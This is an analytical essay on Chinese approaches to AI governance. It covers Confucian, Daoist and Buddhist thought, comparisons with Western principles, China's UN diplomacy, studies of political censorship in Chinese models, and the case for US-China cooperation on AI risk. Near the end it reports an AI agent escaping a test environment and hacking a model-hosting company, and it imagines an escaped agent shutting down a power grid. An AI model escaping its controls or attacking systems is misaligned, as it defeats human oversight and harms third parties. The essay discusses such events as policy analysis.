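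Steps 4 and 5 are the best part of the argument because they provide a good foundation for rules on accountability. If goodness is a matter of human conduct, nobody has to find it inside the software. When a hospital manager blames the algorithm for a bad decision, Liu can reply that people chose its data, its target and the ward where it runs, and can ask those people for their reasons.

The argument does not derive values from facts, though. "People decide what AI does" is also a fact, and what those people ought to want does not follow from it. One government might think public order matters most, while another puts individual liberty first. Both could accept all six steps and still write opposite laws on facial recognition.

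Chinese philosophy has resources for this problem that Liu does not use. Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BC, held that people are born with the beginnings of compassion and shame, so becoming good means completing what they already are. That would connect a fact about humans to a moral demand. But Xunzi, a later Confucian, thought human nature was bad and needed correction through training and ritual. The difficulty is also less serious for Western advocates of "AI for good" than Liu suggests, because they can state the value as a separate premise rather than claim to derive it from the technology.

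The idea that AI is a mere tool is also questionable. Zeng, in the same feature, says that AI "has never been neutral". Liu himself worries about loss of control, especially if militaries combine AI with nuclear weapons. If a system can act in ways its makers never wanted, their good intentions are not enough. Liu does ask for reliable human control, emergency procedures and fallback measures, but these are engineering requirements that good intentions do not guarantee. He also thought in 2023 that AI built on existing methods was unlikely to surpass human intelligence, which made the tool premise easier to accept than it is now.

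He proposes the coordinated development of a "human-machine-environment system". "Human" covers managers, designers, manufacturers, marketers, consumers and maintenance staff. "Machine" includes hardware, software and the links between parts of the supply chain. "Environment" means the setting in which government, industry, universities and business work together.

Suppose hospital software wrongly sends a patient home. Investigators who looked only at the developer and the doctor might miss the salesperson who exaggerated its accuracy, the technician who skipped an update and the health department that rushed its adoption. Liu's system would include all of them, and a liability law based on it could divide the blame among them. This is sensible but not unique to the East, since air-accident investigators in many countries already work in much the same way. Liu himself describes his system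 as combining Western rationality and science with Eastern natural principles and ethics.

### Liu's recommendations beside earlier texts

Liu's practical recommendations include human control, accountability, privacy and the prevention of bias. All four had appeared years earlier in the OECD's AI principles (2019) and UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022; adopted 2021). They are also in the seven requirements of a European Union expert group, which *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) compares with a Chinese list.

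| Liu's recommendation | OECD | EU expert group | UNESCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible, reliable human control | Safeguards such as a capacity for human determination | Human agency and oversight | Human oversight and determination |
| A way to hold people accountable | Accountability | Accountability | Responsibility and accountability |
| Personal privacy and data security | Privacy and data protection | Privacy and data governance | Right to privacy and data protection |
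| Prevention of bias in data and algorithms | Non-discrimination and fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness and non-discrimination |

The match with UNESCO's text is weak evidence of Western influence, because China helped negotiate that text. The OECD's principles are a better comparison, since China is not an OECD member, but China had accepted much of their content through the G20, a group of large economies to which it belongs. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) notes that the G20 drew its AI principles from the OECD's.

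Liu's reasons are more distinctive than his rules. The OECD and UNESCO base their principles largely on human rights, while Liu bases his on the character of the people who make and use AI. The difference could matter if, for example, a bank's model unfairly refuses a woman a loan. Human rights give her a claim against the bank, whereas an ethic of good character gives the bank's staff a duty to be fair that she may be unable to enforce. Liu's accountability mechanism would help only if she could use it herself.

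### Confucian roles and the meaning of harmony

Some philosophers have gone well beyond Liu. Many of them took part in a project of the Berggruen Institute, an American research institute with a centre in Beijing. *Context and Inquiry*, a chapter in the project's English-language book, describes 18 months of discussions about what ethical framework should regulate relations between humans and machines and which human values AI should learn. Song's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* sets out the main lines of thought. The philosophers rarely draft rules, so we have to extrapolate somewhat to apply their ideas to a real product. A robot that keeps an elderly widower company at home is a useful test case.

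Confucian ethics begins with relationships. In the interpretation called role ethics, a person is always somebody's child, parent, neighbour or colleague, and these roles carry duties. Harmony means that people in different roles balance and support one another, and it does not require everyone to agree. Song finds Confucian scholars the most alarmed of the Chinese philosophers, because robots in elder care threaten the family ties that Confucianism depends on.

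If a daughter gave her widowed father a companion robot, a European regulator would probably ask whether he had consented to it, whether it was safe and what happened to his data. If the answers were satisfactory, the regulator would have little reason to object. A Confucian might still object, even if the father was happy, because his daughter had used the robot to escape her duty to him. A Confucian rule could require the robot to arrange family visits, or forbid it to play the part of a son or daughter. The two approaches do differ, but such a rule would be cruel to a widower whose children mistreated him and useless to one who had none.

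The Berggruen Institute's *How to Digitalize Confucianism on a Planetary Scale* proposes another change of design, a Confucian approach based on small data. It contrasts Confucianism with Legalism, the ancient school whose strict laws and punishments guided the Qin state. The Qin unified China in 221 BC, and the paper associates their style of government with big data. For the robot, using small data might mean learning the widower's habits from him and the people who know him, without uploading recordings from thousands of homes.

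### All under heaven

*Tianxia*, or "all under heaven", is an old Chinese term for the known world as a single political order. The contemporary philosopher Zhao Tingyang revived it in *The Tianxia System* (2005). He argues that a system of competing states cannot solve the world's problems, because each state considers them from its own point of view rather than the world's. Nobody would be an outsider in the *tianxia* order he describes.

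The idea applies more naturally to international rules than to a household robot. Before a company released a frontier model, regulators would have to weigh possible harm to foreigners as heavily as harm to citizens. Washington would then find it hard to justify chip controls by American interests alone, and Beijing would find it equally hard to welcome open-weight releases for the benefit of Chinese industry if criminals abroad could misuse the models.

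*Tianxia* fits awkwardly with the Chinese government's AI texts, which start from sovereign states and their right to run their own affairs. Zhao starts from the world as a whole, which implies that some decisions should not belong to states at all. Historically, *tianxia* also had an emperor at its centre, and the political scientist William Callahan has argued that a modern version could replace American dominance with a Chinese hierarchy. Zhao replies that the order he describes would belong to everyone rather than to any single nation, but he has not shown how to stop a powerful state from claiming to speak for it.

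### Daoist and Buddhist ideas

Daoists regard humans as part of nature and believe they should follow it rather than try to master it. Song concludes from this that respect for natural ways of life should guide AI and sometimes suppress it. The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives* describes a Daoist distinction between practising the skill, which corresponds to using AI to raise productivity and improve the quality of life, and practising the Way, which means reaching a state of harmony with the technology.

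A company interested only in skill might judge the widower's robot by how many tasks it performed or how long he talked to it each day. A Daoist designer would care more about whether he still slept, walked and saw the seasons change at his own pace, and might build a robot that fell silent for much of the day. This approach conflicts directly with any business that earns money from attention, though many Western critics of social media would agree with it.

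Buddhism extends moral concern beyond humans. Song describes the equality of all sentient beings, meaning beings that can feel, as one of its core teachings. An impact assessment based on this teaching would include the fish in a river that cools a data centre. If an AI system could ever suffer, the assessment would have to include it too.

Song also uses these traditions to explain why some Chinese philosophers worry less than Western ones about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Daoist stories are full of immortals, so the idea of a superhuman being is less shocking. Buddhists expect everything to change, as do readers of the *I Ching*, the ancient book of changes that influenced both Confucians and Daoists.

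This may accurately describe people's attitudes, but it is poor evidence about how dangerous AI is. Being used to stories about immortals does not make a powerful machine safer, and accepting change does not help a regulator decide which changes to stop. Song also reports that many of the philosophers doubted machines would ever exceed human intelligence, a view that was easier to defend when Song was writing than it is today.

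A more useful idea, common to all three traditions, is self-cultivation, the lifelong work of becoming a better person. Song argues that humans will not create morally sound AI until they are more reflective and responsible themselves. Liu holds a similar view, and the idea has a practical use in training engineers and managers. But it is a slow way to regulate AI, because moral education takes a lifetime.

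### Zeng Yi's human-AI symbiosis

Zeng Yi's proposal has had the most influence on policy documents. He was the lead author of the Beijing AI Principles, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released in May 2019. The principles call for "optimizing symbiosis" between humans and AI. Global Policy Journal's *Contextualizing China's AI Governance* traces this idea to the Confucian philosophy of harmony.

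Zeng called human-centred principles "somewhat short-sighted" in a 2019 interview quoted at length in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (Zhu, 2022). He said that they describe humanity's relation to nature badly, and that they will be inappropriate if future AI systems become conscious or become moral agents, able to bear responsibility for what they do. He also argued that humans will need to change to live with AI, in addition to AI adapting to humans.

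A regulator who took this seriously might add duties for users to the usual duties for developers. An AI law could also require a review if scientists found good evidence that a system had interests of its own. Neither would do much for the widower and his robot today. Western philosophers have also debated the moral status of machines for decades, so the question is not unique to Eastern thought. Zeng included it in a set of government-backed principles, which most other drafters had not done.

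Zhu describes how Zeng, as one of the drafters of UNESCO's Recommendation, then proposed "harmonious symbiosis" as one of its core values. Several Asian and African experts and government representatives approved. Others could not accept the word "harmony" or the phrase "a community with a shared future for mankind", which is also one of Xi's slogans. The final text refers instead to "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". It also provides that AI should not threaten the coexistence of humans, other living beings and the natural environment.

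The drafts support a modest version of this account. UNESCO's first draft, from September 2020, named the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles among seven initiatives from outside government. The final preamble names none of the seven, so the omission was not specific to the Harmonious principles. The drafters also added "multicultural" to their description of the ethical framework, which kept part of Zeng's idea but not his vocabulary.

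Beijing has not gone as far as Zeng. The 2023 Initiative's people-centred approach is much closer to the principles he criticised than to symbiosis. Yet Zeng praised that approach in the Global Times. He may think it is right for current systems but inadequate for future ones, though the Initiative contains no such distinction.

### What the comparisons found

Several researchers have compared Chinese and Western principles more systematically. Fung and Etienne closely compared the EU expert group's seven requirements with eight principles from an expert committee under China's science ministry. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) dates the Chinese list to June 2019. The two lists have similar headings, and both cover fairness, privacy and safety, but their verbs differ. The European text requires AI to be fair, while the Chinese text tells developers to eliminate prejudice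 "as much as possible".

Fung and Etienne trace this difference to history. They think the EU list protects individuals against specific harms because it comes from the Enlightenment and Europe's experience of totalitarian rule, while the Chinese list points society towards an ideal because it comes from a Confucian belief in virtuous government. They consider the two lists complementary and recommend adopting both. Their reading is plausible, but two documents are not enough to establish whether culture or the political system caused the difference.

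Zhu used a much larger sample, drawn from what Chinese scholars write for one another. Zhu searched China's main academic database for "AI ethics" and kept 262 journal articles, nearly all from 2019 and 2020. The most common concerns were privacy (99 articles), equality (95), threats to human agency (88) and responsibility (58). Zhu found that Chinese scholars mostly share the concerns of scholars elsewhere about existing AI systems. They also preferred law to soft guidance, with 69 articles proposing legislation and 52 proposing ethical principles. More articles cited the EU's data protection law (43) and the EU expert group's guidelines (40) than the Chinese ministry's principles (21).

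Zhu's sample has limits. It came from a single search term, and only seven of the articles had an author from the hard sciences. The articles also mentioned scandals at foreign companies far more often than scandals at Chinese ones, and Zhu suspects that authors or journals may have avoided criticizing Chinese cases.

The most detailed comparison of government and company documents is *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, by Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025). They read 430 passages from 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in the original languages and graded the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak. Overlap was strong on transparency to users and on reliability, and at least moderate on every major risk except privacy. It was weaker on methods of governance, including liability and the disclosure of information.

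Siddiqui and colleagues left out international declarations, so they compared what each country tells its own people and companies, which is usually more reliable than what it says in diplomacy. But they did not formally measure how consistently they coded the passages. Also, 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many from an order by President Biden that his successor later revoked.

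Even where the overlap was partial, the differences often had little to do with ancient philosophy. One Chinese test of AI models lists hazardous chemicals under illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order focused more on whether AI would make a chemical weapon easier to build. The Chinese approach probably comes more from two decades of internet censorship than from Confucian thought.

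Siddiqui and colleagues found less agreement on privacy than on any other risk. Fung and Etienne explain that China's guidelines restrict companies but leave the state with full access to personal data, which they connect to a Confucian habit of trusting the heads of state and family. Yet privacy was the leading concern among the Chinese scholars in Zhu's sample, so it is hard to treat the government's position as the view of a whole culture.

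### Is there one "East"?

Critics call the contrast between East and West essentialist because it gives a vast and varied population a single fixed character. One example of what they criticise is an Asia Times article that describes China's motivation for developing AI as "less ideological than civilizational". Hine and Floridi (*Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, 2022) think it is too narrow to treat US–China differences as a clash of civilisations. They see room for dialogue and mutual growth despite serious obstacles.

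Critics can find some support in the survey figures that Fung and Etienne themselves cite. In a 2020 poll by the Pew Research Center, 72% of people in Singapore and 69% in South Korea thought AI was good for society, compared with 37% in France. Those figures fit a Confucian explanation, but the figure for India was 67%, and Confucius has had little influence there. Japan has a Confucian and Buddhist heritage, but its people place relatively little trust in their government. China's own history is also mixed. In the May Fourth Movement of 1919, reformers rejected Confucian values in favour of "Mr. Science" and "Mr. Democracy", and later leaders revived the idea of a harmonious society as part of the national identity.

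Defenders can answer that a tradition may influence people without determining what they think. Song writes about "certain aspects" of three traditions and "some" philosophers, and accepts that human-centred thinking is now common in industrialising China. In this more careful version of the claim, Chinese philosophy is a source of ideas that anyone can use, just as non-Greek Europeans use Aristotle.

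But those ideas do not all lead to the same conclusions. A Confucian who wants to protect the family and a Daoist who could befriend an artificial being would write different rules for the widower's robot. A Legalist would want records of everything it saw. Zhu found one group of Chinese scholars defending human-centred ethics and another appealing to Eastern heritage to reject it.

The disagreement among Eastern thinkers does not make Chinese philosophy useless, since Western thought is just as divided. But an appeal to "Eastern wisdom" settles very little until the speaker says which Eastern thinker they mean and why that thinker is right.

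### Philosophy as a diplomatic brand

The most suspicious reading is that the language of wisdom and harmony makes ordinary state interests sound ancient and generous. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, by Rebecca Arcesati, argues that the terms in the science ministry's eight principles have meanings particular to the Chinese Communist Party. On this account, "societal security" means stability as the party defines it, and "human-machine harmony" may signal an intention to prepare the public for more monitoring. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of several governments' frameworks, likewise finds that China ranks state security and collective welfare above individual liberties and national development above ethics.

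One reply to the charge of branding is that every major power does the same. Backer argues that the EU and the United States also project their own frameworks abroad, and that each framework reflects the political and economic model it came from. Another reply is that an idea can be sound even if a government promotes it for selfish reasons. Zeng's own work also counts against pure branding. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) argues that no set of AI principles is complete, and that people should connect them instead of choosing one.

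A better test of sincerity is whether a government accepts the parts of a tradition that are inconvenient to it. *Minben*, the doctrine Lu finds behind the 2023 Initiative, includes a limit on rulers. Mencius ranked the people first and the ruler last, and held that a ruler who abused the people could lose the right to rule. A modern version, based entirely on Chinese thought, might allow citizens to challenge the police over a faulty facial-recognition match. Lu cites the doctrine to show that the state should serve the people, but does not discuss what they may do when it fails to.

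## The critics' case: influence abroad and state control

Critics of China's AI diplomacy think Beijing wants it to bring China more power and wider acceptance of state control over information. They rarely object to its language about fairness and shared benefits. In *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, Basu (2026) argues that Beijing wants the world's AI rules to mirror the Chinese Communist Party's norms at home. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive*, a commentary from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute on Xi's July 2026 speech, calls the diplomacy "largely self-serving".

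### Whose interests does openness serve?

The Strategist's commentary quotes Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, who says that China wants access to foreign models, chips, talent and research because it needs them at this stage. Export controls restrict some of that access, which gives China a reason to call for openness. The commentary also accuses Xi of a double standard. He complained about states that stretch the concept of national security too far, yet Beijing treats trade, data and rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics) as security matters when that gives it an advantage.

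Academic accounts tend to be milder. *Shaping AI's Future?* traces China's preference for state-led governance to its domestic system, in which civil society groups have little influence. On this reading, Chinese officials promote the kind of government they know in international forums, and a hidden plan isn't needed to explain why. Qiao-Franco and van Beek put more weight on fear of isolation. They describe how China led three joint statements at the UN Human Rights Council in 2023 and 2024, on protecting disabled people, children and women from harm by AI. Other states often criticise China there, so the statements helped it look constructive. The statements also stressed respect for every country's sovereignty, which would worry Basu.

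One reply to the critics is that all large powers promote their own standards and companies. Basu accepts this, and says that the United States shaped internet governance to reflect democratic values and to benefit Western firms. The US government is open about doing the same with AI. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack", meaning everything from chips to applications.

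This addresses the complaint that China is self-interested, but not the complaint about its political model. A norm of free expression lets people criticise the country that promotes it, including its companies, whereas a norm of non-interference shields that country from criticism.

### From selling networks to writing rules

Basu describes how Chinese exports, beginning with infrastructure, could end up changing international norms. Under the Digital Silk Road, the technology branch of the Belt and Road, Chinese companies have sold 5G networks, facial recognition and other systems in Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America. Huawei holds critical positions in the AI stacks of several countries, which gives Beijing some leverage over how they use the technology and which technical standards they follow. Basu also mentions allegations that Chinese suppliers left hidden access for espionage.

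China also runs workshops and seminars for developing countries on AI technology and governance, and has set up cooperation centres, including one with Laos and one in Shanghai for the BRICS countries. Officials who learn to regulate AI from Chinese instructors, on Chinese systems, may well model their own countries' rules on China's.

Beijing then needs a friendly body in which to turn these relationships into common positions, and Basu expects WAICO, which began with 29 signatories, to be that body. Its members could settle their views among themselves and then argue for them as a bloc at the UN. China already has some experience building such groups, since it and Zambia co-chair a UN "Group of Friends" on AI capacity-building.

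In the last stage, state-centred rules would become normal. A government that removes political answers from a chatbot would no longer have to defend itself, because it could cite agreed UN language about respecting national conditions. Basu calls the exports and the diplomacy "two sides of the same coin" because the exports increase China's material power and the diplomacy makes its approach look legitimate.

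The early steps are well documented, but the later ones are mostly forecasts. Basu says only that China will "likely" use WAICO this way, and wrote before WAICO had any members. The best example of success at the UN is the 2024 resolution on capacity-building, which links AI to development and national sovereignty. But the General Assembly adopted it by consensus, so it shows that China can write a text nobody wants to oppose, not that it can lead a bloc to victory over Western objections.

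Countries can also buy Chinese equipment without adopting China's politics. Basu reports that developing countries use Chinese products selectively and attend the seminars without endorsing Beijing's vision. He also wrote in May 2026 that they had not backed its new institutions, though the 29 signatures have since weakened that point.

Recipient governments and companies have their own reasons for choosing Chinese technology, which is often cheaper and easier to deploy. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, cites the head of a Nigerian start-up that builds on DeepSeek's models, who values them because they are flexible, cost little and support local control of data. The argument that recipients are making their own choice is stronger for AI models than for 5G, because a national 5G network is much harder to replace than a downloaded model.

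The US withdrawal from cyber diplomacy has left governments seeking help with AI fewer alternatives to China. According to Basu, the Trump administration cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy staff and budget. It also left the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build their skills. Its AI Action Plan says little about diplomacy beyond countering Chinese influence. China's offer may therefore be the most attractive one for a ministry that wants its officials trained. That makes it harder to blame the ministry for accepting, but the training may still be poor or politically slanted.

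### The precedent of cyber sovereignty

Critics think China's AI diplomacy resembles its long effort to change how the world governs the internet. China based that effort on the principle of cyber sovereignty, under which each country controls the internet at home. EU Cyber Direct, a European research project on cyber diplomacy, notes that the principle also includes an equal footing for each country in international governance, and sees it as a means of protecting the Chinese regime. The United States supported the rival multistakeholder model, in which companies, engineers and civil society groups share decisions with governments.

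China lacked the influence to challenge that model in the 1990s, and few countries at first copied the Great Firewall, its system for blocking foreign websites. It later created its own venue, the World Internet Conference. In *World Internet Conference and China's Promotion of Cyber Sovereignty*, Yang used language-processing software and close reading to analyse official documents and Chinese media reports about the conference. Yang found that China promoted cyber sovereignty in terms familiar to members of the Non-Aligned Movement, the states that stayed out of both Cold War blocs. WAICO closely resembles the conference, since both are forums where China hosts a sympathetic audience.

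The campaign had some success at the UN. In 2012, governments met to renegotiate the treaty of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms. China wanted the agency to have a larger role, while the United States did not want any intergovernmental body to govern the internet. Hulvey (2022) statistically analysed votes on changes at the agency and found that China's appeal to sovereignty mobilised "statist" countries, those that favour a strong role for government. In 2019 the UN adopted a resolution on cybercrime that China, Russia and North Korea backed and the United States opposed (Axios, *Russia and China get a big win on internet "sovereignty"*, 2019).

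The multistakeholder model nevertheless survived. In December 2025 the UN finished its twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, the process that set the terms for much of this debate. International IDEA's *A sigh of relief for democracies* welcomed the result because it reaffirmed the model, strengthened human rights commitments and made the Internet Governance Forum, the main multistakeholder meeting, permanent.

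Governments did gain a little. Global Partners Digital (2025) describes developing countries' complaints that governments and companies in the Global North increasingly make decisions that affect them. A late dispute over whether to give governments their own segment of the Forum ended in a compromise, a governmental dialogue that everyone else may also join. The Internet Governance Project (2025), which had wanted to end the whole summit process, was much less relieved than International IDEA. It thought the notable outcome was that the Forum now belongs to the UN, an organisation of states.

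Over more than a decade, China rallied governments that already tended to agree with it and won some votes, but it did not replace the system it disliked. Basu draws the same lesson and thinks governments are unlikely to align fully with Beijing on AI either. The Strategist's commentary adds a clearer failure, the treaty against weapons in outer space that China and Russia proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014. Even countries that wanted binding rules did not support it.

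Domestic practice has changed more than the international rules. Internet shutdowns, blocked websites and online surveillance are now common in Iran and Russia, and in democracies such as India and Indonesia. Basu attributes this mainly to domestic politics rather than to China. A government facing protests can decide to shut down the internet without Chinese advice. Talk of sovereignty has also spread for reasons other than Chinese influence. *An attractive alternative*, an academic article on China's approach to cyber governance, notes that some Western countries now emphasise data sovereignty, and that the EU thinks it needs digital sovereignty to protect its market.

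### What Chinese diplomats say at the UN, and what they leave out

If China is trying to make state-centred rules normal, its diplomats' speeches should show it. For *Framing AI at the UN* (2026), Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło of the University of Lodz in Poland collected 794 Chinese-language documents, mostly speeches, that China's UN mission published in 2024 and 2025. They used a text-analysis program to label passages by theme and count how often two themes appeared in the same passage.

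Development was the largest theme, with 33% of the 8,451 labelled passages, while AI had only 4%. Of the 412 overlaps between AI and another theme, 40% were with development, 29% with governance and 13% with security. Only 7 were with Western hegemony, which is surprisingly few if AI diplomacy is mainly a weapon against Washington, although the speeches also include attacks on "small circles" and technological decoupling that don't name the United States.

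Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło conclude that the central feature of this language is "the deliberate use of normative ambiguity". Chinese diplomats repeat words such as "fairness", "inclusiveness" and "people-centred" but seldom define them. Governments with very different political systems can therefore agree, and China makes no commitment that an outsider could check. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło also find that the language omits some subjects, especially surveillance, domestic control of algorithms, cross-border data flows and how anyone would enforce the principles.

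China's statements are vague, but the study does not show that this is deliberate. Counting themes cannot reveal intentions, and the researchers did not compare China's speeches with those of other countries, whose diplomats also use vague words to get agreement. The statements on AI that they quote all date from 2024. The 2025 Action Plan has since gone into more detail on data and safety testing, though it has no means of enforcement either. The silence on surveillance is more telling, because it is the use of AI for which other governments criticise China most, although few countries volunteer to discuss their own policing at the UN.

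### Political censorship in exported models

Basu suggests that a Chinese model might censor content about liberal norms, such as the right to protest, wherever in the world people use it. Several researchers have tested this directly.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The models from outside China refused less than 3% of the time. Some answers were worse than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Pan and Xu say they have not proved that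 Chinese regulation caused the difference, and most of the models they tested date from 2023.

A voter in Kenya may never ask about Liu Xiaobo, so the restrictions' influence abroad depends more on whether they affect questions about other countries. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with English requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests when they concerned China and 24% when they concerned a foreign country. Kimi, for example, helped plan a petition in a Canadian city but not the same petition in Chinese cities.

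American models showed a smaller version of the same pattern, refusing 23% of the requests about China and none about the foreign country. Basu's prediction is too strong for English, since the Chinese models usually helped with foreign politics. But they would still refuse someone organising a petition abroad far more often than American models would. Liu and colleagues also compared how the two groups handled harmful requests, such as help rigging an election. The Chinese models were more cautious about the political ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

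Answers that change the subject are harder to notice than refusals. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, tested four Chinese models for such answers, using 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi began with Australia and moved on to the peaceful development of China under the Communist Party. The table gives the share of answers on the ten most sensitive topics in which Chinese content or official rhetoric replaced much of the answer.

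| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

The topic of the question triggered these answers, regardless of the country's relations with China. Questions about food, geography or most economic matters did not trigger them, except when they concerned Taiwan. The test has weaknesses: another AI model scored the answers, and the researcher asked each question only once per language and reached the models through an intermediary service that may have altered their behaviour. Even so, the models differed enough to suggest that a buyer's choice of Chinese model matters a good deal.

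How closely a model follows the party line can also depend on the language used, and here the evidence is more favourable to China. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. This finding is fairly credible because it favours a Chinese company but comes from a rival government. CAISI had been harsher about DeepSeek, whose models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American ones, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

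Many people will use Chinese models without knowing it, through products that local companies have built on them. Colville and colleagues, funded by a Swedish government agency, tested models from ten companies and found none entirely free of official Chinese messaging. NurAI, a DeepSeek-based Malaysian assistant for Muslim users, gave a balanced answer in English about Taiwan's history as a country. But when the testers typed "it's" instead of "its", the assistant replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. The tests were small and qualitative, with three attempts at each question.

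*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports an experiment with a more reassuring result. CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, trained a small model on the outputs of a DeepSeek model, a process called distillation, and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. The DeepSeek model said there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, while the new model said there was. CTGT tested only one pair of models and does not know why the censorship failed to carry over. A company that adapts Chinese weights, as NurAI's makers did, may still end up with a censored model.

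Some of the censorship in these products is local. Colville and colleagues report that models that Indian companies built on DeepSeek refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. A model that a university in the United Arab Emirates built on Qwen accurately described abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen in English, but called the same information unreliable in Arabic. Open-weight models, whether Chinese or American, let any government or company add its own restrictions.

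Buying American models does not completely avoid Chinese influence either. The *Nature* article *State media control influences large language models* (2026) shows that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably when people ask in Chinese. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus were among the models that did this.

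### Telling self-interest from bad faith

A self-interested government wants rules that help it and will follow them even when they are inconvenient. It is acting in bad faith if it urges principles on others but intends to drop them as soon as they work against it. Most of the evidence so far fits either description, so distinguishing between them requires asking what China would do differently in each case.

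Exported Chinese models can be judged by China's own principles. A model that answers a question about Australian policy with Chinese party slogans seems to conflict with the clauses on sovereignty and manipulating public opinion in the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. This may be an accident, if companies trained their models cautiously to satisfy regulators at home and that caution carried over to the versions used abroad. If Australia complained and Beijing let the companies remove the political restrictions from their foreign services, an accident would be the better explanation. If Beijing refused, it would be putting its own control of information above the respect for sovereignty that it urges on other countries.

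Beijing said in its July 2026 position paper that no country should have to take sides. Its treatment of countries that mix suppliers would also help show whether it follows that principle. A WAICO member might buy American chips, or exclude Huawei from its 5G network on security grounds. If that member kept its training places and its influence in the organisation, China would be honouring the principle even though its own companies would lose sales. Quietly punishing the member would suggest that China accepts a country's choice only when it favours China.

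Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło leave open whether China prefers the UN because it is inclusive or because developing countries give it a friendly majority there. The two motives would lead China to act differently if that majority wanted something Beijing disliked, such as limits on facial recognition by the police. China would negotiate and might accept an unwelcome result if it valued the UN for its inclusiveness, but would probably try to move the subject to a body where it had more control if it valued the UN only as a convenient venue.

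## For and against cooperating with China on severe AI risks

A government can doubt China's motives and still want to work with it on severe AI risks such as AI-aided attacks and loss of human control. Most American proposals for cooperation assume that China will act in its own interest. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls trust between the two powers "both unrealistic and unnecessary". Opponents reply that talks would give China technology or time in exchange for promises that nobody could check.

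### Why rivals might cooperate

Some AI harms cross borders, no matter who causes them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) helped contain the agent.

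An accident could also look like an attack. Suppose an AI agent that a Chinese laboratory was testing escaped and shut down part of the American power grid. Washington might have only hours to decide whether Beijing had done it deliberately. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), Xiao warns that governments will find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque. Even a hostile government therefore has a reason to want a contact in the other capital.

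The United States and China can also undo each other's caution. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and it withheld the model from the public. In an interview with The Wire China, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby worried about what happens when a Chinese laboratory releases the weights of an equally capable model. The best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind, so withholding a model may give defenders little time to repair their software.

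China is exposed to American carelessness in the same way. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the Chinese Communist Party fears its own labs, which it thinks it controls, less than an American lab that rushes out a model under pressure from investors. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's rule. This argument is a guess about what Chinese leaders think, but it doesn't assume that they care about anyone else's safety.

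Fear of a rival can also weaken caution. Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about a rival's safety measures will assume there are none, and so feel more pressure to race. Talks would ease that pressure only if the information they provided were reassuring. If American officials learned that a Chinese laboratory barely tested its models, that would confirm their fears. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, also thinks Silicon Valley companies feel this pressure more from one another than from China.

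The other main argument is historical. Mallaby points out that the United States made agreements with the Soviet Union under Nikita Khrushchev, who had stationed missiles in Cuba. The two countries relied on deterrence to manage their rivalry and on non-proliferation rules to reduce the danger that others would get nuclear weapons. Mallaby thinks AI needs a similar division, because China and the United States both want to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists.

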